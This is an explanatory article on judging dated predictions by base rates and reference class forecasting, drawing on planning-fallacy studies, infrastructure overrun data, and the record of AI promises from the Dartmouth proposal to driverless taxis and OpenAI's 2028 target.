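# Judging dated AI predictions by the record of similar projects and promises

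## What is base-rate reasoning about delivery dates?

Base-rate reasoning about a delivery date means judging the date by how similar promises turned out, before studying the plan behind it. The past cases used for comparison are the *reference class*, and the *base rate* is how often an outcome, such as delivery on time, occurred among them. Psychologists set out the method for forecasts in general in the 1970s, and the British government adopted a version of it for large transport projects in 2004. People can apply it without understanding how the promised thing works, which is its main attraction but also the reason it can go wrong when the new case really differs from the old ones.

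Base-rate reasoning has an obvious use in judging the dates that AI companies name. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported "strong progress toward creating an automated AI researcher by March of 2028", meaning a system that can carry AI research forward under human supervision. An outsider cannot check whether the work is on schedule, but she could ask how often organisations that set a date for something nobody had yet built met that date, how late the others were, and how many gave up. She could also ask whether the company thinks the date is the most likely one, since it may have announced a date it only hopes to meet.

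### The inside view and the outside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman talked Israel's Ministry of Education into a high-school course on judgment and decision making. He gathered some teachers, some of his students and a curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, to write the textbook. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'* that after about a year of weekly meetings, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters, and felt it was making good progress. He asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to give the ministry a finished draft. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

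He then asked Fox how much longer other teams that had built a curriculum from nothing had needed from the same stage. Fox said that about 40 per cent of them had never finished, and he could not think of one that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. He rated the present team slightly below average. Fox had known this history but had not connected it with his own written estimate, which was as hopeful as everyone else's. The team discussed it for a few minutes and carried on. It finished the book eight years later, after the ministry had lost interest.

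Dan Lovallo, a business-school researcher, and Kahneman used this story in 2003 to explain two ways of forecasting to executives. The written estimates came from the *inside view*, a forecast built from the plan and details of the case, such as the number of chapters and the time the first two had taken. Fox's answer about other teams came from the *outside view*, a forecast built from the outcomes of a reference class. The inside view gave a worst case of thirty months, but no comparable team had finished that quickly, and there was a substantial chance the book would never be finished.

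It illustrates the idea well but is rather weak evidence, because Kahneman himself calls the accuracy of the outside view in this one case a fluke, and Fox was recalling a handful of teams from memory. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report for the American defence research agency, gives a better, more general argument, using the example of a building site. The builders finish on time only if materials arrive on schedule, nobody strikes, the weather stays good, and many other things go right. Each mishap is unlikely, so a planner who considers them one at a time can reasonably dismiss each. But if, to use invented numbers, ten independent hazards each have a 7 per cent chance of causing a delay, the chance of avoiding all ten is 0.93 to the tenth power, or about 48 per cent. The project is then more likely than not to be late, even though the planner judged each hazard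 correctly. Someone who asks only how long such buildings usually take doesn't need to list the hazards, because past completion times already include their effects.

### How late students hand in their theses

The *planning fallacy* is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take despite knowing that similar work ran late. It is a failure to use what one knows, so a low guess from someone with no experience is not an example of it.

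The best-known measurements come from Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. In their first study, they telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were in the final semester of an honours thesis. They asked each student for a best estimate of the day they would submit, and also for the dates they would submit if everything went as well as it possibly could and as badly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded the actual submission dates.

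| Estimate | Mean days predicted | Mean days taken | Students finished by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 55.5 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 55.5 | 48.7% |

More than half of the students missed even the date they had given for the worst case. The correlation between predicted and actual days was still 0.77, so students who named later dates tended to finish later. Past records can help correct estimates like these, which rank the students well but are too early.

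To test whether the students were just reporting hopes, Buehler and colleagues asked people in a second study how sure they were of finishing everyday tasks by the time they had predicted. For academic work, their average confidence was 74 per cent, but 37 per cent finished by then. Telling some of them beforehand that the researchers would check the predictions made no difference. In a third study, students thought aloud while predicting. Plans for the task made up 71 per cent of their remarks, and past problems made up 1 per cent.

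The fourth and fifth studies are less often retold, but they help show how well an outsider can predict. Students who only recalled how earlier assignments had gone stayed too optimistic. Students who also wrote a scenario connecting that history with the new assignment lost the bias, and 60 per cent of them finished by the predicted time, against 29 per cent of a control group. They now erred about as often in one direction as in the other, but their average miss, early or late, was 1.9 days, against 1.8 in the control group. Using the history had removed the bias without making individual predictions more accurate. The researchers then gave other students the details of the control group's assignments and asked them to predict when each person would finish. These observers guessed 8.5 days on average, while the people doing the work had guessed 5.5 and taken 6.8. The observers were therefore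 too pessimistic, and no more accurate than the people doing the work.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning scholar who has spent decades collecting data on cost overruns, questions how far findings about students apply to engineers or executives. In *Survival of the Un-fittest* (2009), he points out that the experiments come mainly from simple, non-professional settings, and finds it unlikely that a whole profession would make the same innocent mistake decade after decade. Some evidence does support applying the findings to professionals. Kahneman and Tversky cite a 1970 study in which engineers underestimated repair times at power stations, and add that the fallacy often occurs even where underestimating is penalized. The literature review in *Backward planning*, a later article on the same bias, also includes work-related tasks.

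Flyvbjerg's preferred explanation is that many overly early dates are intentional. In *Delusions of Success*, a short reply to Lovallo and Kahneman, Flyvbjerg (2003) said that they underrated the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get ventures started. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, later treated honest delusion and strategic deception as separate causes that can operate together. The distinction matters to anyone trying to fix the problem, because incentives and accountability do nothing for an honest delusion. It matters less to an outsider judging a date by past outcomes, because both causes make dates too early and the record already includes their effects.

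### Three steps

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, reduced the outside view to a procedure, *reference class forecasting*:

1. Choose a reference class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics to mean something and narrow enough for the comparison to be fair.
2. Establish the distribution of outcomes in that class: how many projects came in on time, how many a little late, how many very late or never.
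3. Place the new case in that distribution.

The first step causes most of the difficulty because its two requirements conflict. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a publisher who wants to predict the sales of a new book. The class of all hardback novels is large, but many of them have little in common with the new book. Books by the same author are more similar, but there are few of them, and the new book's sales may fall outside the range of the earlier ones.

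Choosing a reference class is harder still for new technology, as Flyvbjerg concedes. For some questions there may be hardly any class to choose. Kahneman and Tversky gave the example of predicting when an effective cure for leukaemia will be found, where an expert has little to use beyond the details of the case. The date of an automated AI researcher seems to be a similar question, since nobody has delivered one. Kahneman and Tversky's partial remedy was to compare a different quantity. Development costs are hard to compare across technologies, but the percentages by which projects overran their budgets are easier to compare, because overruns depend on how realistic the planning was, a factor common to very different fields. The same approach works for time. A predicted date for an automated AI researcher can be compared with the many earlier dates people have given for things that did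 not yet exist.

The third step does not oblige anyone to ignore the details of the case. Kahneman compares it to guessing a woman's height. If all you know is her city, you guess the city's average; if you then learn that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team, you guess higher. How far to move depends on how well details of that kind have predicted outcomes before. Kahneman and Tversky put this as a formula:

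corrected estimate = class average + *r* × (estimate from the details − class average)

Here *r* is the correlation between such estimates and actual outcomes. Suppose an editor expects a manuscript to sell 12,000 copies, books of its type average 4,000, and *r* is 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies. It would be 4,000 if *r* were zero and 12,000 if *r* were one. The two psychologists suggested the procedure as a way to improve practice, and said that no one had yet tested it systematically.

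### Keeping score

Turning past promises into a distribution requires a few more terms, which I introduce with an invented robotics company. The company has made four promises, and someone is now compiling its record.

| Promise | Months promised | Months taken | On time? | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | yes | 1.0 |
| B | 12 | 18 | no | 1.5 |
| C | 24 | 60 | no | 2.5 |
| D | 12 | undelivered after 48 | no | above 4.0 |

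The *hit rate* is the share of dated predictions that came true, as worded, by their date. Here it is one in four. The *slip ratio* is the actual time from announcement to delivery, divided by the time promised. Kahneman's textbook was estimated to take about two years and took eight, so its slip ratio was roughly 4.

Promise D is a *censored case* because it was still undelivered when the record was compiled, so its final delivery time is unknown. Leaving such cases out makes the company's record look better than it is. The three delivered promises have an average slip ratio of 1.7. With D included at the lowest value it can still have, the average is at least 2.25. The median, halfway between the two middle values, is 2.0 however late D turns out to be, which is a good reason to prefer medians in records of this kind. The thesis study also has censored cases. Four of the 37 students had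 still not submitted two semesters later, and the average of 55.5 days leaves them out, so the true average delay was longer. The 29.7 per cent figure does take them into account, since it is 11 out of all 37 students. A promise whose date still lies ahead, like OpenAI's, does not yet count as a hit or a miss.

Suppose promise A was "a robot that folds laundry". The company showed one folding identical towels on a laboratory bench and declared success, but a customer with a basket of mixed washing would say the promise is still open. An *operationalisation* restates a prediction precisely enough for two judges to agree whether it came true, such as "a robot on public sale folds nine of ten garments from a mixed household basket without help". A may well fail that test, which would lower the company's hit rate from one in four to zero. Whoever compiles a record should fix the restatement before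 looking at the outcome, and should stay close to what the speaker said, because a stricter test can turn a kept promise into a miss.

### What kind of statement is the date?

A *forecast* is a statement of what the speaker believes will happen, preferably with a probability attached. A *target* is a date an organisation works towards, which may not be the date it thinks most likely, since managers often set targets early to keep people moving. A *binding commitment* is an obligation with some consequence for failure. For example, British Columbia joined Canada in 1871 on the condition that a transcontinental railway reach its coast by 1881. The builders drove the last spike in 1885, a slip ratio of 1.4 (14 years instead of 10).

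People treat deadlines differently from their own predictions. In the second study by Buehler and colleagues, 62 students had academic tasks with outside deadlines. Only 39 per cent finished by the time they had predicted, but 81 per cent met the deadline. The students were much more reliable at meeting deadlines than at predicting when they would finish, so a reference class that mixed the two would produce a hit rate that describes neither.

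The statement that something *could* happen by a certain year is weaker than any of these. It is compatible with a 5 per cent chance or a 95 per cent chance, and the speaker was not wrong if the year passes without the event. A hit rate should leave out such statements unless the speaker gives a probability.

Journalists do not always distinguish targets from forecasts. When OpenAI first announced the March 2028 date, in autumn 2025, its chief executive Sam Altman added, "We may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. The Information, a technology news site, reported the same announcement as a "very specific prediction" of what the company "expects", and a year later Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reported that the company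 hoped to meet the date. Altman's wording describes a target, so the date is most naturally compared with other organisations' targets. If March 2028 passes without an automated researcher, OpenAI will have missed a target. Whether its leaders also made a bad forecast would depend on how likely they thought the date was, and Altman's remark does not give a probability.

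## How late do ambitious projects outside AI run?

Large projects usually finish late. In most of the records below, the average or median overrun is between 20 and 60 per cent of the planned time, and about one nuclear construction project in five took more than twice as long as planned. Two research programmes, the fusion reactor ITER and the Human Brain Project, set dates for things nobody yet knew how to do, and have missed those dates by more.

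Project researchers usually report an *overrun*, the extra time as a percentage of the time planned, so an overrun of 40 per cent is a slip ratio of 1.4. They measure it from a *baseline*, the estimate they treat as the promise. Planners revise their estimates many times, and later estimates tend to be closer to the outcome, so readers need to know the baseline to interpret an overrun.

### Reactors, roads and software

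The best-known figures come from a database that Flyvbjerg and his colleagues built over decades. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, it holds more than 16,000 projects from over 20 fields and 136 countries, going back to 1910. In their 2023 book *How Big Things Get Done*, Flyvbjerg and Gardner report that nearly 48 per cent of big projects finish on budget, 8.5 per cent finish on budget and on time, and 0.5 per cent do both and deliver the expected benefits.

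The 91.5 per cent includes projects that opened on time but went over budget, so it is not the share that ran late. The share that finished on time could in principle be anywhere from 8.5 to about 60 per cent. About 48 per cent of projects kept to their budgets, and 8.5 per cent were both on budget and on time, so 18 per cent of the on-budget projects were on time. If the over-budget projects were no more punctual than these, which seems likely, at most 18 per cent of all projects in the database finished on time.

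For *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026) took figures only from owners' accounts, auditors' reports and similar written records, and used the estimate at the final investment decision as the baseline. Organisations that keep good records and share them are probably better managed than most, so the authors expect projects in general to do worse than their sample. The published results cover cost, for 11,011 projects of 23 types. Solar farms cost 1 per cent more than estimated on average, nuclear power stations 120 per cent more and nuclear waste stores 233 per cent more. The authors attribute much of the difference to repetition, since a solar farm consists of thousands of identical parts and most nuclear plants are one-offs.

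Schedule figures are easier to find for single kinds of project. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019), commissioned by a Swiss energy foundation, covers nuclear power stations and waste stores. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's major roadworks projects* (Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok, 2016) compares the city's roads with roads elsewhere. *Double Whammy* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) gives the most detailed description of a sample of 1,471 information technology projects.

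| Projects | Number | Baseline | Schedule overrun | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power and waste storage | 200 | decision to build | median 40% | one in five above 104% |
| Roads in 34 countries | 863 | decision to build | mean 38% | standard deviation 85 points |
| Hong Kong roads, early estimate | 22 | acceptance in principle | mean 58% | standard deviation 103 points |
| Hong Kong roads, late estimate | 25 | ready for tender | mean 18% | standard deviation 29 points |
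| Information technology | 1,471 | approval | mean 55% | mean 68% where costs ran furthest over |

The nuclear study gives the fullest distribution. If each of its 200 projects had been planned to take ten years, half would have taken 14 years or more, one in five more than 20, and one in twenty more than 26. Fewer than one in ten finished on time or early. The worst overrun was 2,200 per cent. The sample includes only completed projects and a few that were at least three-quarters built. It leaves out abandoned reactors, so the distribution describes how late a nuclear project will be if it is finished.

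The researchers compared the opening dates of Hong Kong's 25 most recently completed roadworks costing more than 100 million Hong Kong dollars with estimates from three stages of planning. As planners learned more about each road, the average overrun fell from 58 per cent at the first stage to 30 at the second and 18 at the last, when the work was ready to go out to tender. But the share of projects that ran late was eight in ten at the first two stages and nine in ten at the last. A few very late roads raised the first-stage average. The median overrun at that stage was 26 per cent in the set the researchers used for forecasting.

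In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011) found that IT projects ran 27 per cent over budget on average, but that one in six was a "black swan", and these cost three times their budgets on average. The clothing company Levi Strauss budgeted less than $5 million for a new computer system. When it switched the system on in 2008, it had to close its three US distribution centres for a week and took a charge of $192.5 million.

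The extreme cases were much less extreme in time than in cost, with an average schedule overrun of 68 per cent, against 55 per cent for the whole sample. *Overspend?* (2013) shows a similar pattern in public-sector projects. The typical project there had no cost overrun but took 24 per cent longer than expected, while the black swans took 41 per cent longer. The nuclear researchers also found that very large overruns were rarer in time than in cost. Cost records are therefore a poor stand-in for schedule records, because someone who used them to predict lateness would expect too many very long delays.

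The 55 per cent may still be too low. Budzier and Flyvbjerg counted a project as finished once it had spent 90 per cent of its budget, but a software project can spend that much and still be far from working. Most of the sample, 1,180 projects, came from filings by US federal agencies. The rest came from public auditors and from 20 of the roughly 200 organisations the researchers approached.

In this field, reported delays depend heavily on how researchers find their projects. Among the earlier studies that Budzier and Flyvbjerg review, a pooled analysis of ten surveys found an average schedule overrun of 22 per cent. The Standish Group, a consultancy, once reported 222 per cent, but academics objected that it had sampled mostly failures. Finance directors in one survey said only 7 per cent of projects were on time, while project managers reported much milder delays on their own projects.

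Small ventures run late too. In *The Dynamics of Crowdfunding* (2014), the management scholar Ethan Mollick followed 381 design and technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter that had reached their funding goal and owed their backers a product. More than 75 per cent delivered later than the founder had advertised, though few failed outright. Projects that had raised more money tended to be later, perhaps because a founder who had planned to make a few hundred watches in a workshop now needed a factory.

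### ITER and the Human Brain Project

Fusion power is a better test of dates for things nobody has made than roads or payroll systems, whose builders know they can be made. ITER, an experimental reactor under construction in the south of France, is meant to release ten times as much power from fusion as its operators put into heating the fuel. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement to build it in 2006. Its managers have since replaced the schedule several times.

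| Schedule of | First operation | Fusion with deuterium and tritium | Years left until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | – | – |
| 2010 | 2019 | 2027 | 17 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 | 19 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | 15 |

If the ITER reactor starts in 2034, it will have taken 28 years instead of 10, a slip ratio of 2.8. The comparison is a little unfair, because "first operation" originally meant a brief test of an incomplete machine, and the 2024 plan skips that test and starts with a more complete machine. The dates for the main experiments, which need deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen, don't have this problem. They slipped by 12 years between 2010 and 2024, so the experiments came only two years closer in that time.

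ITER's delays have so far come mostly from engineering and organisation. Seven partners make the parts separately, and some parts arrived with the wrong dimensions or developed cracks. Physicists can't test whether the hot fuel will behave as they expect until the machine runs, and any problems they find then could add further delay.

The Human Brain Project went wrong in another way. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who was leading a project in Switzerland to simulate small pieces of rat brain, told an audience in Oxford that it was possible to build an artificial human brain within ten years. The European Union later chose his proposal for a ten-year flagship programme, which began in 2013. The next year hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter complaining about its aims and management. The programme then changed its leadership and concentrated on shared databases and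 computing tools. In 2015 Markram's group published a simulation of about 31,000 rat neurons, compared with the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain.

The programme closed on schedule in 2023, but without the simulated human brain that Markram had described. His claim is a censored case with a slip ratio already above 1.7, and no one is now working to that plan. When a programme has a fixed end date and a fixed budget, it can do little about delays except reduce its goal. The Olympic Games have a fixed opening date and mostly fixed events, but their spending can grow. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024) finds that every Games has gone over budget and suggests the fixed deadline as one reason. Anyone compiling a record of delivery dates therefore needs to check whether a project finished on time by overspending or by delivering less.

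Two programmes are too few to estimate how often ambitious projects finish on time, and people remember these two partly because they went badly. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a 15-year plan and announced in 2003 that it had finished, two years early. That announcement counted a sequence with gaps as finished, and researchers did not publish one without gaps until 2022.

### When does the clock start?

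The Hong Kong planners were 58 or 18 per cent too optimistic, depending on which of their estimates one treats as the promise. Dutch cost figures depend even more on the choice of estimate. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports that estimates rose by an average of 19.7 per cent between the decision to build and the start of construction. During construction, the projects came in 4.5 per cent below the revised estimate, so measuring only from the start of construction would show no overrun.

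In *Debunking Fake News in a Post-Truth Era* (2018), Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who study construction management, made this central to their attack on Flyvbjerg's work. They argued that the overruns he reports are large because he measures from the decision to build, when the design is still immature. Between that decision and the construction contract, clients add things, and regulators and residents demand changes. They think it is wrong to count the cost of a different, larger project as an error in forecasting the original one, and they find much smaller overruns when they measure from the contract. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) describes this debate as one between "evolution theorists", who blame changes in scope, and "psycho strategists", who blame optimism and deception.

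The dispute is older than that exchange. In 1999 the managers of the Great Belt and Øresund links, two large crossings in Scandinavia, complained about Flyvbjerg's figures for their projects. They said he should have excluded the changes that politicians had approved and started from the budget set after them. In *Megaprojects and Risk* (2013), he and his co-authors reply that they understand why managers would prefer not to answer for a period when they were not in charge, but that the accepted standard is the estimate at the decision to build. Flyvbjerg and several colleagues defended the same standard against Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui in 2018. In their 2026 paper, Flyvbjerg and colleagues explain that this baseline tests whether decision-makers were well informed when they chose to build. A baseline at the tender stage has its own bias, because contractors bid low to win the work.

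The contract is the right baseline for assessing a contractor, who did not choose the design, but a public promise should be judged from the date the promise was made. People relied on that promise, and a sponsor who later enlarges the project has still failed to deliver by the date given. Flyvbjerg's baseline, the formal decision to build, is closer to the promise than the contract is, though sponsors often name a date in public well before that decision. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui's objection is much stronger as a point about causes, because an overrun measured from the decision to build does not show that anyone forecast badly or lied.

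### Optimism or misrepresentation?

In *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects*, Flyvbjerg (2005) reports that cost overruns in 258 transport projects from 20 countries stayed constant over 70 years. His argument that the overruns are not innocent errors depends heavily on this lack of improvement.

I think this rules out optimism too quickly, because people can know a history and still not use it, as Seymour Fox did. The trend is also less uniform than it first appeared. In *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015), cost overruns rose over time for dams, fell for rail, and had no clear trend for the other six project types, though some of the groups were small. In Hong Kong, cost estimates became more accurate as planners used more realistic unit costs.

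A better test compares forecasters who have different incentives. American cities compete for federal rail grants, so a city gains by making its railway look cheap, while road money usually arrives in blocks, without competition between individual projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out that average cost overruns are about twice as high for rail as for roads. Researchers who collected the stated reasons for inaccurate traffic forecasts found deliberate slanting named as a main cause for 25 per cent of rail projects and for none of the road projects. However, planners also build many more roads than railways, and that extra practice should reduce honest errors.

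Companies such as 3M and du Pont build both familiar chemical plants and *pioneer* plants, the first of their kind. They have similar reasons to be honest or dishonest about each, but their forecasts are worse for the pioneers. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied 44 pioneer plants and found that they cost more than twice the initial estimate. A year after start-up, about half were producing less than 75 per cent of their intended output. Deception can't easily explain why the same firms do so much worse with new technology, but honest optimism and technical difficulty can. Video game publishers, by contrast, release titles often and get quick feedback, yet keep announcing dates they miss. Flyvbjerg and colleagues classify this as deception, intended to stop customers from buying a competitor's game in the meantime.

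Some planners have admitted to misrepresenting costs. In British interviews that Flyvbjerg describes, one local transport planner said, "You will often as a planner know the real costs", and explained that high costs reduce the chance of national funding. Martin Wachs, an American planning scholar, heard similar accounts from transit forecasters. These admissions show that misrepresentation happens, but not how much of the average overrun it causes. Other researchers have found smaller overruns. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2013) includes two such studies. In a Dutch study, researchers found overruns of between zero and 20 per cent and did not think strategic behaviour had a major effect. In a statistical study, James Odeck found an average overrun of only 7.9 per cent.

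The dates that planners give in private would be the most direct evidence of whether they misrepresent their schedules or are too optimistic. If an organisation's confidential forecast is later than its public one and turns out to be about right, the public date was a misrepresentation, or at least a target that people mistook for a forecast. If both are too early, the planners were too optimistic. Researchers rarely see confidential forecasts. The thesis students come closest to a pure case of optimism, since they had no funding to win and still finished late.

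### Does reference class forecasting improve accuracy?

The Hong Kong researchers tested the method on 18 roads. For each road, they used the other 17 to calculate an *uplift*, the percentage to add to the cost estimate, and checked whether the enlarged budget would have covered the actual cost. Uplifts meant to cover the cost half the time did so for 9 of the 18 roads. Uplifts meant to cover it 80 per cent of the time did so for 14, or 78 per cent.

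These results are close to the intended rates, but the test is easier to pass than it looks. About half the members of any group fall below its median, and leaving out one member at a time changes that very little. The test covers only cost, although the study also produced uplifts for time. It also doesn't compare the method with alternatives, such as the allowances for risk that Hong Kong's officials were already adding.

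Project-management researchers Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke made that kind of comparison in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (2016). Using data from real projects, they compared the method with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs through the plan thousands of times with randomly varied task lengths, and earned value management, which projects the final cost and date from the work completed so far. Reference class forecasting was the most accurate for both cost and time. This is the best evidence for the method here, because managers use both alternatives and the test included completion dates. The test covered projects for which the researchers could find similar completed ones.

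Even within a well-chosen class, delays can vary widely from project to project. For a Hong Kong road at the first stage of planning, the researchers recommend adding 26 per cent to the planned time for an even chance of finishing by the new date, and 75 per cent for a four-in-five chance. A road planned to take eight years would then be given about ten years in the first case and fourteen in the second.

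The correction can also be too large. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that Hong Kong's early budgets tended to be too high once they included the officials' own allowances for risk, so a further uplift would have tied up money unnecessarily. In Britain, a transport department official told them in 2012 that projects were now under control and the uplifts had become too large. He may have been right, or the department may have cancelled its worst projects before they could overrun, which the researchers say had happened in a number of cases. Either way, uplifts calculated from older projects no longer fit the new ones.

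## How did AI deadlines turn out, from the Dartmouth proposal to driverless cars?

AI researchers and companies have missed most of the dates they named, often by more than builders miss theirs. Half of the nuclear projects described above took at least 1.4 times as long as planned. Google took about 1.6 times as long to offer the public a driverless taxi as one of its founders had promised, and computers took about four times as long to beat the world chess champion as two of AI's pioneers had predicted. Other companies gave up. But people rarely defined what they were promising, so whether they kept a promise can depend on how it is read.

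### Ten men for two months

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, asked for "a 2 month, 10 man study" at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. The people who would run the project were therefore estimating it at 20 person-months. Participants would try to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. The four proposers thought a carefully selected group could make "a significant advance" in one or more of these problems.

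The Dartmouth proposal promised much less than a thinking machine built in a summer, though people often retell it that way. It was still optimistic about what stood in the way. McCarthy and colleagues conceded that existing computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the main obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". If they were right, a few good people with time to think could make a lot of progress.

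According to *Dartmouth workshop*, an encyclopedia article, a Rockefeller Foundation official was unsure whether there would be money for such a visionary project. The foundation paid about half of what the organisers wanted. The meeting took place on schedule, but participants came and went, and mostly worked on their own problems. The most impressive work shown there was the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had largely designed it before the summer began.

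A generous judge could score the prediction as a hit by counting the Logic Theorist as a significant advance, although the summer's joint work did not produce it. The proposal doesn't define "significant", so we can't compute a slip ratio. If we instead scored its long list of aims and dated fluent use of language to the chatbots of the early 2020s, the slip ratio would be above 60, but nobody had promised to achieve that aim.

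### Simon and Newell's four predictions

In November 1957 Simon gave a lecture he had written with Newell to a meeting of operations researchers, and a journal printed it early the next year. The lecture made four predictions, each to be fulfilled "within ten years". Conversable Economist's blog post *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints them.

| Prediction for 1967 | What happened | Slip ratio |
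|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 | about 4 |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | A program proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996 | 3.9 or more |
| A computer writes music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date | – |
| Most theories in psychology are programs, or statements about programs | Has not happened | above 6.9 |

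All four predictions missed the deadline under any strict reading. Simon and Newell wrote their own programs, but they were forecasting a whole field's progress, and other people did most of the work that later fulfilled the predictions.

Chess is the clearest case, but even its date is debatable. Deep Blue beat the champion in a match but did not win the title. Five months later, Crocker (1997) objected in a forum post, *Re*, that IBM had built the machine specifically to beat Kasparov and that it would probably have failed in the championship's preliminary rounds. There was little left to dispute by 2006, when the commercial program Deep Fritz beat the next champion, Vladimir Kramnik. Using 2006 as the date would raise the slip ratio to 4.9.

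Whether the theorem prediction came true depends on what counts as "important". In the mid-1960s, within the prediction's ten years, an interactive program called SAM helped settle an open question in lattice theory, a branch of algebra. But few mathematicians would call the result important, and people guided the program. Mathematicians had tried for about 60 years to prove the Robbins conjecture when a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved it. People had already stated the conjecture, so the program proved the theorem but did not discover it.

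Read loosely, Simon's music prediction had come true before he made it. He told his audience that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing, and that "a competent judge" found the result aesthetically interesting. He didn't say how many critics would have to agree, or how much aesthetic value would count as considerable. By the 1990s the composer David Cope had a program whose imitations of Bach some listeners mistook for real Bach, but there is no obvious year in which critics as a group accepted computer music.

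The psychology prediction concerns what researchers would choose to do rather than what machines would be able to do. The blog's version ends with theories in the form of "qualitative statements", which many psychological theories already were. Gigerenzer and Goldstein's chapter on Simon continues the sentence with "about the characteristics of computer programs". Psychologists borrowed a lot of vocabulary from computing, but most of their theories are still neither programs nor descriptions of programs.

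In an exchange of emails (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. None of the four came true by its deadline, but his view is defensible if the dates don't matter, since computers now do at least the first and, on most readings, the second and third.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

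In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year programme to build a new kind of computer, which would use many processors at once to draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge. The ministry funded the work, and the main electronics companies lent engineers to a central laboratory in Tokyo under Kazuhiro Fuchi. The planners aimed for machines that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second.

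The 1981 planning report had also set targets for such computers. They would recognise speech, interpret pictures, and translate between languages with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90 per cent accuracy, leaving the remaining 10 per cent to human translators. These goals alarmed governments in the United States and Europe into funding programmes of their own.

The laboratory reported its final results at a conference in Tokyo in June 1992. It had built parallel machines with up to 512 processors and passed 100 million inferences per second, the bottom of the target range. Its researchers also demonstrated programs for legal reasoning and analysing proteins. The Fifth Generation met its hardware targets on time, with a slip ratio of about 1.

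By then the managers had dropped most of the work on speech, pictures and translation from the central plan. Machine translation became good enough for everyday use in the 2010s, which gives a slip ratio of about 3, though the 1981 target included no measure of accuracy. The special hardware found few buyers because ordinary computers had become fast and cheap. Like the Human Brain Project, the programme had a fixed end date and met it by delivering less. It would count as a success if judged by its engineering plan, but as a failure if judged by its public promise.

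### Five promises of self-driving cars

Driverless cars are a better source of comparisons, because many companies promised similar things within a few years of each other. They used one phrase, "self-driving", for three different products:

- In *supervised driving*, the car steers and brakes, but a person has to watch the road and is responsible for what happens.
- A *limited driverless service* carries passengers with nobody on board to take over, in areas and conditions that the company has chosen. Remote staff may help a car that gets stuck.
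- *Unrestricted autonomy* means that a car can drive itself anywhere a competent person could.

These five announcements were among the best known. Each company controlled its own engineering, though it needed regulators' permission to operate in many places.

| Company | Announced | Promise | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (now Waymo) | September 2012 | Ordinary people will experience self-driving cars within five years | September 2017 |
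| Nissan | August 2013 | Several commercially viable "autonomous drive" models | 2020 |
| Tesla | December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | end of 2017 |
| Ford | August 2016 | A fully autonomous taxi without steering wheel or pedals, in high volume | 2021 |
| GM Cruise | November 2017 | Driverless taxis at scale in dense cities | 2019 |

The next table is current as of early December 2026. Where a company named only a year, the slip ratio uses the end of that year as the deadline.

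| Company | Supervised driving | Limited driverless service | Unrestricted autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (now Waymo) | 2017, public trial in Phoenix | 2020, Phoenix; ratio 1.6 | no; above 2.8 |
| Nissan | 2019, hands-off on Japanese motorways | no; above 1.8 | no; above 1.8 |
| Tesla | on sale before the promise | 2026, Austin; about 5 | no; above 5.5 |
| Ford | 2021, taxi trial in Miami | no; above 1.9; gave up in 2022 | no |
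| GM Cruise | in testing before the promise | 2022, San Francisco; 2.2; closed in 2024 | no |

The five companies' hit rate is either 100 per cent or zero, depending on what they were promising, which the announcements mostly left undefined. All five had achieved supervised driving by their deadlines, two of them before they made the promise. None had a limited driverless service by then, though three delivered one later. None has delivered unrestricted autonomy.

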